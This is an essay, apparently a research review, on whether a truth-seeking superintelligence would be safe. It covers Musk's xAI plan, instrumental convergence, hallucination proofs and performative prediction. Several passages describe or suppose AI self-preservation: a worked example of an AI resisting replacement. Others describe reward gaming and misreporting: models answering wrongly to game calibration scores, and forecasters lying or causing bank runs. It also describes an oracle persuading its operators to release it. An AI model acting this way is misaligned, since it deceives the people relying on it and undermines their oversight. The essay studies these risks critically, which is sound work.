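Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone. In an online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they object that happy, healthy and free humans are not an especially efficient way to produce truths. The land that feeds a city could hold solar panels and computers instead. People spend most of their time on things other than research, and free people can refuse to take part in an experiment. An AI that valued only truth would compare these uses of the land by how much each helped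 it learn, and it could choose the computers without bearing anyone ill will.

Musk's point about the tiny increase in robots is somewhat persuasive. An AI with access to the whole solar system would gain little from taking the Earth as well, and it could not rerun human history if it lost the original. At first, though, it might have only the Earth's resources. Musk's point is also a reason to preserve information about people, which detailed scans or a small captive population might provide nearly as well as eight billion free people.

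Arguments like these work by counterexample. If one can coherently describe an AI that finds people interesting and harms them, then finding people interesting does not imply keeping them alive, free and well. A counterexample doesn't show how likely such an AI is, so it cannot refute a claim that things will probably go well. Musk told Patel that "these things are only probabilities", but he gave no estimate, and comparing people with rocks doesn't provide one. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and predict that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal. This also assumes that the AI could take what it wanted. The danger would be easier to estimate if we knew what goals training produces.

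### Whether developers could install the goal

In reinforcement learning, developers reward behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Alexander imagines an AI that developers reward whenever it does something curious. It uncovers Mayan cities in the jungles of Guatemala, sends probes to the icy moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity. It may have the goal they intended, or it may be curious only about things that already exist. The difference would not show up in training, but once the AI was powerful enough, it might ban people from having children because more people would make things more complicated.

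Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think that training an AI to seek truth would not make it robustly care about truth, and they see Grok's public failures as an early illustration. Both arguments apply to any particular goal a developer wants to install. Alexander thinks that Musk's plan makes the problem worse in some respects. Developers can practise on obedient AI systems now, because customers want systems that follow instructions, but it is less clear what customers would use a maximally curious system for. A near miss could also be especially bad, because some of the goals closest to benign curiosity involve vivisection.

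Musk's answer is to train AI against reality. If an AI designs a rocket engine, engineers can test the engine, and deception can't make a bad design work. Patel objected that the AI could be right about the physics and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk agreed that people want more from an AI than correct physics. He hopes for better tools for looking inside models, so that engineers can trace a mistake or an attempted deception to its origin.

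Patel's objection seems right. A working engine is evidence that the AI has accurate beliefs about engines, but the AI would need those beliefs whether it valued truth, engines or money. Patel also mentioned the physicists of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, who made real discoveries. Musk replied that a scientist stuck in such a system need not believe in it. That may be so, but the scientists' regard for truth still did not stop them from serving those regimes.

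Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, at least for now. Musk could order an obedient AI to be maximally curious, then order it to stop if it started vivisecting people. He would have no such control over an AI that put curiosity above his orders. An obedient AI would also obey people with bad intentions. Alexander expects governments to handle this about as well as they handle such people today, so some risk would remain.

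### Why truth gives reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown

An AI with almost any final goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it can usually do more to achieve that goal while it is running. For similar reasons, it will usually want more computers, energy and money, and it will not want anyone to change its goal. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that very different final goals give reasons to pursue the same means. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

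Suppose an AI cares only that scientific questions get answered, no matter who answers them, and its operators want to replace it. If it lets them, it expects its successor to answer 10 questions. If it resists, it has a 5% chance of staying on and answering 1,000, and otherwise nobody answers any. Resisting yields 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 answers on average and complying yields 10, so the AI resists even though it will probably fail. Extra computers would let it answer more than 1,000 if it stayed on, which would give it even more reason to resist.

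There are exceptions. An AI whose goal was to finish one calculation by Tuesday would have little use for Wednesday, and one that trusted its successor to do better than itself would be happy to make way. But truth is an unusually open-ended goal. There is always another question, and an AI that has answered one can always look for more evidence that the answer is right. (A predictor without goals would not have these reasons, if developers can train one.)

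Musk told Patel that to understand the universe "you have to be curious and you have to exist", and inferred that a truth-seeking AI would want intelligence to spread and last. By the same reasoning, the AI would have a motive to protect its own existence against its operators. Musk also said that humans would not control something vastly more intelligent than they are, so on his view nobody could correct it. Mowshowitz complains that Musk never explains how his plan deals with instrumental convergence, which is true at least of the interview.

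### Programmed morality and forced falsehoods

Musk might still be right that the alternatives are worse. NBC San Diego reported that one of his reasons for avoiding a programmed morality is that somebody would have to decide whose morality it was. Alexander sympathises, because he finds it creepy to build one culture's values into an AI and fears that this could end moral progress. But Musk would also be choosing a goal for everyone if he chose curiosity, and he could not reverse the choice if it went badly.

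His other reason is that an AI's goal could be inverted. "If you make Luigi, you risk creating Waluigi at the same time," he said, according to CMSWire, referring to a video game hero and his opposite. The idea is that a system that represents a goal in enough detail to pursue it also has nearly everything it needs to pursue the reverse, so a small disturbance might flip it.

Alexander doubts that such inversion happens much. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism. When he asked it for good things about a series of historical figures and then about Hitler, it refused to praise Hitler, and he never saw it flip into a Nazi. This was an informal test of one chatbot in 2023, so it is fairly weak evidence about future systems. He also argues that even if inversion is common, a curious AI could flip too. It would then prefer boring moon rocks to interesting people, and might sterilise the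 Earth to get rid of the people. Inversion therefore gives no reason to prefer curiosity to morality.

Musk cites the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a warning against making an AI lie. In his telling, the computer HAL was ordered to take some astronauts to a monolith without letting them know what it was, and concluded that it had to deliver them dead. Mowshowitz reads the story as being about an AI that does what people ask for rather than what they want, which seems closer to the plot. HAL could carry out both orders without saying anything false, and it would have needed to care about the astronauts' lives to see what was wrong with killing them.

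Unlike a film, experiments that train models on falsehoods are evidence of how real systems behave. If they show that Musk is right about the danger, developers should avoid training a model to state what it disbelieves. That is an argument for honesty, but a system can be honest without having truth as its final goal, or any final goal.

### Truth as one value among several

Most of the objections to a truth-seeking AI are somewhat weaker if it also values other things. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal, as long as it is not the whole plan. Musk seems to have moved in this direction too, as he told Patel that he would remind Grok to expand human consciousness. He thinks this goal follows from wanting to understand the universe, but if it did, Grok probably wouldn't need to be reminded of it.

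How much a second value helps depends on how the AI weighs it. Suppose that the AI in the shutdown example also objects to overriding its operators, as strongly as it would object to losing 100 answers. Resisting is now worth 50 − 100 = −50, so the AI lets them replace it. But if it could answer 10,000 questions by staying on, resisting would be worth 500 − 100 = 400, and it would resist. To prevent this, the second value must grow with the stakes or be a limit that the AI will not cross for any number of answers.

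An AI with several well-chosen values seems much more likely to be safe than one that cares only about truth. But its safety would come largely from the values other than truth, and somebody would have to choose them.

### Whether knowing moral truths would make an AI moral

Perhaps nobody would have to choose the AI's values if it could discover the right ones for itself. This would work only if there are objective moral truths, as moral realism holds, and the AI can know them. Knowing that it ought not to harm people would also have to motivate the AI not to harm them.

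Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. In his best-known example, a superintelligence has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and turns all matter, including people, into paperclips.

Dung defends the thesis against several philosophers. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if a superintelligence is better than people at all other reasoning, it should be better at moral reasoning too. People can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence should also be able to see that paperclips are not worth so much effort. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. He bases this partly on evidence about the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. A system that became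 highly intelligent would then normally acquire moral abilities as well, although Railton does not say that it must.

Dung replies that these arguments concern abilities, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about goals. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still care only about making paperclips. It could reconsider that goal, but it would have no motive to change it, since a change would probably mean fewer paperclips. The fact that people revise their final goals seems to count against this, but Dung thinks an AI's final goal may be more like the basic drives people do not revise, such as the need for food and oxygen.

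Olle Häggström tries to use moral internalism to connect knowing what is right with caring about it. On a strong version of this view, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. If there are moral truths and a superintelligence knows them, it would be motivated to act on them. The premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. The figures do not show how many accept both, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

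Dung argues that even strong internalism would not help, because it is a claim about which judgements count as sincere moral judgements and does not predict what an intelligent system will do. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent advice about right and wrong and be completely unmoved by it. Strong internalists can accept that such people exist, and deny only that the professor really judges that she ought to do what she recommends. Similarly, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalism implies only that it was not making a sincere moral judgement. On weaker versions of internalism, moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither.

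According to strong internalism, an AI can't sincerely judge that killing is wrong without being moved by that judgment, so it can't fully know that killing is wrong until it cares. An AI that wanted to know everything would therefore have a reason to start caring, which an AI that valued paperclips would not. But if it cared, it would have to give up some of its experiments on people and whatever it might have learned from them. If it values moral knowledge no more than other knowledge, it might well decide that it would lose too much by caring.

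Dung also sees some support for the orthogonality thesis in how developers train AI. With reinforcement learning, they can make a system very good at maximising almost any score, even a silly one. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle around collecting points instead of playing the game as its designers intended. It is an open question whether developers could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence by training on any score at all. If some scores would not work, there might be limits on the goals a superintelligence could have, and those limits might or might not favour people.

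### Truths that are harmful to release

An AI could discover a truth that would be dangerous for people to know. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", so a correct description of them would have been true long before anyone could give it. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also strengthening safeguards to prevent their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

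These safeguards need not make a model less truthful or honest. A model that declines to explain an attack has not said anything false, although it would be false to claim that no attack existed. But valuing truth does not by itself give the model a reason to decline. That reason comes from caring about the people whose messages and bank accounts the attack would expose. An AI that valued only truth might withhold the explanation for as long as thefts would disrupt its research, then give it once it no longer depended on banks.

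It also matters whose knowledge the AI values. An AI that valued only its own knowledge would have no particular wish to publish what it learned, whereas one that wanted everyone to know the truth would publish by default. xAI's founding team seems to have had something like the second kind in mind. "We're not going to understand the universe and not tell anyone," one of the speakers said at the launch, according to the Readwise transcript.

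Another possible response is to leave some truths undiscovered for a while. The US government asked the companies to pause this research, as VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution in disclosing such discoveries but opposes slowing discovery. She argues that confidence in a cryptographic system depends on its withstanding rigorous scrutiny, and that nobody can assume the mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI add that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Both companies plan to move their systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027. Once most other organisations have done the same, the findings should be much less dangerous to publish.

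Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The July and December findings are equally true, and the company presumably treated them differently because of what an attacker could do with each.

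## Proofs about why trained models state falsehoods

Developers can train an AI to state truths even if nobody knows how to make it value truth, but there are mathematical limits on how well this can work. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a language model trained only on true statements will still produce false ones.

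### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala consider the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They assume that the training text contains no errors, so the model's falsehoods can't be repetitions of other people's mistakes. They also set aside systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, because a model can learn the rules behind them. Their theorem is about arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, or a person's birthday, which can't be worked out from other people's birthdays.

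Any training text will lack some people's birthdays. The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, gives a way to tell how many. If we delete one birthday statement at random, the remaining text lacks that birthday only if that statement was its sole mention. So if 20% of the birthday statements give a birthday that appears nowhere else, roughly 20% of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind will be new to the model. An obituary, for example, may be the only place that gives its subject's birthday, while Einstein's appears many times.

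A model that predicts text well has to allow for this by giving about 20% of its probability to birthdays that are missing from its training text. The text doesn't show which of these are right, and each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to falsehoods, and about a fifth of the model's birthday statements will be false. These errors are mostly about people who are missing from the text. The model may have memorised the birthdays that appear once, which are used here only to estimate how much is missing.

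In its simplest form, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of training documents. It assumes that no unseen statement stands out as especially likely to be true. People who eat the same lunch every day would violate this assumption, because a model could learn their habits.

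In this theorem, "calibration" refers to how often a model generates a statement, not to the confidence it states. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in the kind of text it learned from. Training pushes a model towards this, because a model that gave some group of statements too much probability could predict text better by giving them less. A model that answers "I don't know" whenever it has not learned someone's birthday is badly calibrated in this sense, since obituaries seldom contain those words, but its stated confidence could still be perfectly accurate. The theorem therefore does not imply that a model has to state falsehoods to report its uncertainty correctly.

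### Generating and classifying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a more general result by comparing two tasks. One is to generate valid statements. The other is to classify given statements as valid or not. Half of the statements in the classification test are valid ones, drawn from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If there are *E* possible errors, it accepts a statement when its probability of generating that statement is above 1/*E*, and otherwise rejects it. With *V* valid statements, the theorem is

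error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in classification − *V*/*E* − *δ*,

where *δ* measures miscalibration at the threshold.

To see why, suppose the model wrongly accepts an error. That error makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/*E*, more than twice as much. Now suppose the model wrongly rejects some valid statements, which make up a fifth of the training source and so a tenth of the test. A calibrated model then gives about a fifth of its probability to statements below the threshold. There are only *V* valid statements, and each one below the threshold gets at most 1/*E*, so together they account for at most *V*/*E*, and the rest of that fifth goes to errors.

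If one person's birthday is missing from the training text, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, every date falls just below the threshold of 1/364. The model therefore rejects them all, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The theorem then gives an error rate in generation of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The true rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

The 2023 bound was too loose to be useful for birthdays, as its third term alone is 300/364, or 82%. Kalai and colleagues tighten it and allow for questions and for answers of "I don't know". If each question has *E* wrong answers and a share *s* of the *N* training examples answer a question that no other example answers, then with a probability of at least 99%,

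error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

With a billion examples and *s* at 20%, a calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18.9%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90 and the bound is useless, so the result matters only for large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient algorithm whose error rate is close to *s*, so a calibrated model need not do much worse than the bound. Adding training text in which people admit ignorance doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model will admit ignorance only about as often as they do.

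Many hallucinations have other causes. Models have been notorious for inventing references, even though most books and articles are listed in many places, such as catalogues and their authors' web pages. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) derives hallucination from the efficient use of limited memory, which might be part of the reason. A model may also be unable to represent a pattern. A program that predicts each word from the previous two cannot determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", because "She" is not one of those two words. If half of such sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", the program will complete at least half of them wrongly, however much text it is trained on.

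### Whether falsehoods are inevitable

The theorems apply to models that have completed only the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could use a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be badly calibrated in their sense, but this wouldn't matter to its users.

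*Innovation* (2026) drops the assumption of calibration and considers a model that generates arbitrary statements absent from its training text. If at most *K* of the *U* unseen statements are true, then with a probability of at least 1 − *d*, the share of the model's new statements that are false is at least 1 − *K*/(*dU*). For example, if at most one unseen statement in 10,000 is true and *d* is 0.01, then with a probability of at least 99%, at least 99% of the new statements are false. A model can avoid this only by no longer producing new statements of this kind or by getting information from another source.

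A more abstract line of research studies an algorithm that sees more and more valid strings from an unknown language and has to produce new valid ones. The language can stand for the set of true statements. If the possible languages form a countable collection (one that could be written out as a list, even an endless one), some algorithm will eventually stop making errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi and Wei, 2026) studies larger collections and lets the algorithm make errors forever, but only at a limited rate. It proves that some collections are manageable at one error rate but not at any lower rate. These results don't show how long learning would take, so it is hard for developers to draw practical conclusions from them.

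### Why guessing pays

Developers use the second stage of training to reduce hallucination. It helps, but Kalai and colleagues think the way evaluators score models limits how much. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, and abstaining scores none, so a model maximizes its expected score by always answering. Even a random guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average. Developers choose between models and training methods partly by these scores, so they favour models that guess.

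The remedy is an old one from school exams: take points off for wrong answers. Suppose that an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points and that abstaining still scores 0. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 60% sure of its answer expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. Plain scoring would give it an expected +0.6 for guessing.

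The paper's journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested four leading models of the time on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't.

| Model | Right, without the check | Wrong, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
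|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

(The shares of wrong answers are the differences between the models' scores without a penalty and with a penalty of 1 point. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not intend a fair comparison between companies.)

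The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered every model's score under plain scoring. When scoring included a 1-point penalty, the check raised every model's score, with Grok 4 going from 0.02 to 0.21 points per question.

Kalai and colleagues also propose that a test's instructions should state how errors are scored, since the right level of caution depends on the scoring. When they did this, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than a program that always answered "I don't know."

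### What this means for aiming at truth

"Maximise truth" does not fully specify a training target. If a developer only rewards true statements, the model will guess. If she only punishes false ones, it may never answer. She has to decide how many missed truths are worth one avoided falsehood, and the goal of truth alone doesn't determine that number. The right penalty for a falsehood depends on what people will do with the answer. Kalai and colleagues observe, for example, that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

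A penalty for wrong answers should reduce confident falsehoods, but it can't teach the model a birthday that is missing from its training text. If the model guesses such birthdays, it will be right one time in 365, and the most a penalty can do is make it say "I don't know" instead. A search engine might find the date, but if the search fails, the model must again either guess or abstain.

Penalties also work only where the developer can check the answers, which rules out questions like the one about sunshine in the weather reporter example.

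### The objection that incentives cannot work

In *Incentives or Ontology* (December 2025), Ackermann and Emanuilov argued that no change to the scoring could cure hallucination in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They think that a transformer represents statistical relations between words and does not represent the world at all. Where the training text is thin, it still has to output something, so it produces whatever fits the surrounding pattern. It cannot distinguish a gap in its knowledge from an unusual phrase. Rewarding it for abstaining would only teach it to produce the words "I don't know" in contexts similar to those where they were rewarded before.

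The need to output something is a weak explanation for why models state falsehoods, because "I don't know" is an output. The theorems apply to any system that fits its probabilities to text in the same way, so the problem is not limited to transformers.

The claim that a model cannot detect its own gaps is more serious. But to abstain usefully, a model needs only a signal that tends to differ between its right and wrong answers, not a concept of ignorance, and there is good evidence that models have such a signal. In the experiment above, the check removed about two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers and only a seventh of its right ones. If agreement between two answers were unrelated to truth, the check would have removed the same proportion of each. *CalibraRL* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, likewise found that accuracy tended to rise with a model's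 confidence, though many of the wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that this kind of signal comes from the text, not the world. If every source gives the same wrong birth date for someone, a model will probably repeat it consistently and pass its own check. Penalties can therefore make falsehoods rarer but cannot guarantee that an answer is true.

Their evidence comes from an experiment in Ackermann and Emanuilov's *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025). The Licensing Oracle is a program that checks a model's answer before the user sees it. It breaks the answer into simple claims, such as that one river is a tributary of another, and looks each one up in a database. It also applies rules, such as that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If any claim fails, the user sees "I don't know" instead of the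 answer.

They tested it on questions about rivers in the United States. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered 50.1% correctly on its own and 89.5% when it could retrieve relevant passages. A system with the Oracle scored 89.1% and, by their measure, gave no false answers to questions that the database did not support. The results for 595 questions about philosophers were almost the same. To teach a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to abstain, they replaced its wrong answers in the training data with "I don't know", but only 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate.

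The perfect result is much less impressive than it sounds, because the questions and the database the Oracle checked answers against both came mainly from DBpedia, a collection of facts extracted from Wikipedia. The Oracle approves only what is in the database, so if DBpedia has the wrong length for a river, the Oracle will approve the wrong length. A language model had also filled in about 15% of the river attributes. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that this is a potential circularity, that they ran each test only once, and that they assumed the program would always extract claims correctly.

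More importantly, the experiment did not test incentives, so it does not show that penalties fail. Gemma learned to imitate examples of abstention, and nobody scored its answers with a penalty for errors. The measure of appropriate abstention is also odd, because it counts "I don't know" as appropriate only if the database lacks the answer. A model that has not learned a river's length therefore loses marks for answering "I don't know" if the length is in the database. The experiment does support using a good database where one exists, which Kalai and colleagues had already recommended in effect with their list of questions and answers.

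### Whether developers have adopted penalties

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. A few months later, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that subtracts as many points for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and subtracts none for abstaining. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, includes this test in its main index of model intelligence, so penalties for wrong answers now have some influence on how the leading models rank.

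The results show why a model's accuracy and its tendency to guess should be measured separately. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its peers, but it also gave more wrong answers and declined to answer less often, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*. In later results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, while MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

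Researchers have also started to train models with penalties for errors. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes one earlier method, TruthRL, that deducts 1 point for each wrong answer, and another that trains a separate model for each penalty size. Its own method trains a single model to follow whatever confidence target it is given. It is less clear whether the big companies train their main products this way. OpenAI's published guidance ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but, as Kalai and colleagues note, it doesn't give numbers.

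A badly designed reward can also teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose a developer rewards a model only for the accuracy of its stated confidence, using the Brier score. A model that is 50% sure of its best answer expects a score of 0.25. It can get a perfect 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found models doing much the same thing by answering "I don't know", which the training counted as wrong. They did this more often when their accuracy was low. Rewards under which a deliberate error never increases the expected reward generally reduced this behavior.

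## Proofs about predictors whose answers change events

A model that gives wrong answers on purpose to perfect its confidence score doesn't change the world, but a forecaster whose answers people act on can improve its score by changing what happens. If it says that a bank will fail this week and the bank does fail, the forecast was true on the correspondence theory, whether the forecaster worked out that the bank was insolvent or frightened its customers into withdrawing their money. A developer who rewards forecasts only for matching the world therefore rewards the forecaster for making its predictions come true as well as for working out what will happen.

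A performative prediction changes the chance of what it predicts. It can raise that chance, like the forecast about the bank, or lower it. For example, if a traffic app forecasts a jam on a bridge, drivers may stay away and the jam may never form.

### When the accurate forecast scores worst

Suppose a newspaper prints an AI's forecast *p* of the chance that a concert will sell out. A high forecast makes readers hurry to buy tickets, so the real chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6*p*. The AI's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is then

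(0.2 + 0.6*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (0.8 − 0.6*p*)*p*² = 0.2 + 0.2*p* − 0.2*p*².

| Printed forecast | Real chance once people have read it | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The only accurate forecast is 50%, and it gets the worst score. An AI that maximized its score would announce either a 0% or a 100% chance that the concert would sell out, and either forecast would be off by 20 percentage points.

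This is because the expected score is the event's uncertainty, *q*(1 − *q*), plus the forecast's inaccuracy, (*q* − *p*)², and this forecaster can change both. Here *q* is now the real chance of the event. A forecast of 100% adds 0.04 for inaccuracy but cuts the uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.16.

Weaker influence sometimes removes the problem. If the real chance were 0.3 + 0.4*p*, the accurate forecast would still be 50%, and it would score best. But this is an exception. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, unless it is a forecast of certainty. For example, if the real chance is 0.24 + 0.2*p*, the accurate forecast is 30%, but the AI scores best by forecasting about 23%, which makes the real chance about 29%.

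They also show that, with two outcomes and the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the real chance is at most half the strength of the influence, so at most 0.3 for the concert. In their simulation of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities (the square root of the summed squared gaps) averaged 0.10.

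Their most worrying example is a newspaper AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. They choose a formula for the readers' reactions under which three different forecasts would be accurate: 10%, 60% and 90%. None of these gets the best expected Brier score, where lower is better. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run becomes 94.6% and the expected score is 0.054, whereas an accurate forecast of 10% would score 0.09. An AI that optimized only its score would therefore announce that a run was certain, and probably cause one.

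### Attempts to repair the score

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation in a model where the user can also audit the forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, even without audits, a score for events with two outcomes can make the best forecast as close to accurate as the developer likes, as long as the developer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. But every such score has extremely uneven stakes. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. They also prove that no score can make the best forecast arbitrarily close to accurate for events with three or more outcomes.

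*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) suggests asking for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and the outbreak is certain without it. A forecast of 80% then prevents the outbreak and a forecast of 20% lets it happen, so no single number is accurate. The forecaster can still correctly say that there will be an outbreak without distancing and none with it.

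This gives the forecaster a new reason to lie. In a medical version of one of their examples, treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 25%, and a hospital uses whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster reports both figures, the hospital uses A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the hospital uses B and the expected score improves to about 0.19. Because no patient receives A, the false forecast goes undetected. Boeken and colleagues prove that no standard score removes such incentives for every way people might respond.

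One of their remedies is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the patients do, with a small bonus for accuracy. This aligns the forecaster's incentives with the hospital's, but someone then has to specify which outcomes are good, and accuracy is no longer the main goal. Another remedy is to penalise only the inaccuracy, (*q* − *p*)², and not the uncertainty. The hospital would have to estimate the real chance from at least two patients on each treatment it uses. This could work for a common treatment but not for a one-off event such as an election.

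Oesterheld and colleagues describe changing the training procedure instead. Suppose there are many similar concerts, and the newspaper prints a forecast for each. The developer records how many sell out, then trains the next forecaster on that record as if nobody had read the forecasts. If the first forecast is 90%, then 74% of the concerts sell out, so the next forecast is 74%. Printing that forecast makes the real chance 64.4%, and the forecasts continue to fall towards 50%. Training never rewards a forecaster for moving the event, because it compares each forecaster only with records that the forecaster could not affect. The same process would also reach an accurate forecast for the bank, but that forecast would be 10% if the first one was below 60%, and 90% if it was above. The forecasts would be honest in both cases, but the bank would be much worse off at 90%.

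### Oracles that score only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is far more intelligent than people, wants to escape, and knows an answer that would persuade its operators to release it.

Their counterfactual oracle gets a reward only for answers that nobody reads. A random process hides a small share of the answers, and an automatic system scores each hidden answer against what later happens. For every other answer, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before reading the answer. The oracle therefore can't increase its reward by manipulating the people who read its answers.

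The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. If the concert had a 30% chance of selling out without any forecast, the oracle would predict 30%, and the chance would rise to 38% when the newspaper printed this. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 would thus earn 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody read, but not for those that people did read.

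This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent the predicted harm. If the oracle says that a dam will burst, engineers can repair the dam and the oracle isn't penalized. The paper also proposes a variant that computes its answer as if nobody would read it, so operators don't have to hide any real answers.

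A counterfactual oracle can answer only questions that an automatic system can score later. If the question is whether a treatment works, someone has to test the treatment in the cases where nobody reads the answer. When an answer is hidden, the operators also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world that the second had influenced. The scheme also fails if the oracle can manipulate the automatic system.

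Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers, such as "yes" and "no", so that it could hardly persuade anyone to release it. But people do read these answers, so an oracle that has to name the stock that will rise most could still choose one because naming it will push up the price.

### How the Scientist AI is meant to work

All these designs start with a forecaster whose goal is a high score and try to make honest answers score best. The Scientist AI is an attempt to train a predictor that has no goals. Its developer is LawZero, an organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio and colleagues describe the design and argue for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They think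 language models pick up goals by imitating text from people who had goals, and through reinforcement learning that rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them.

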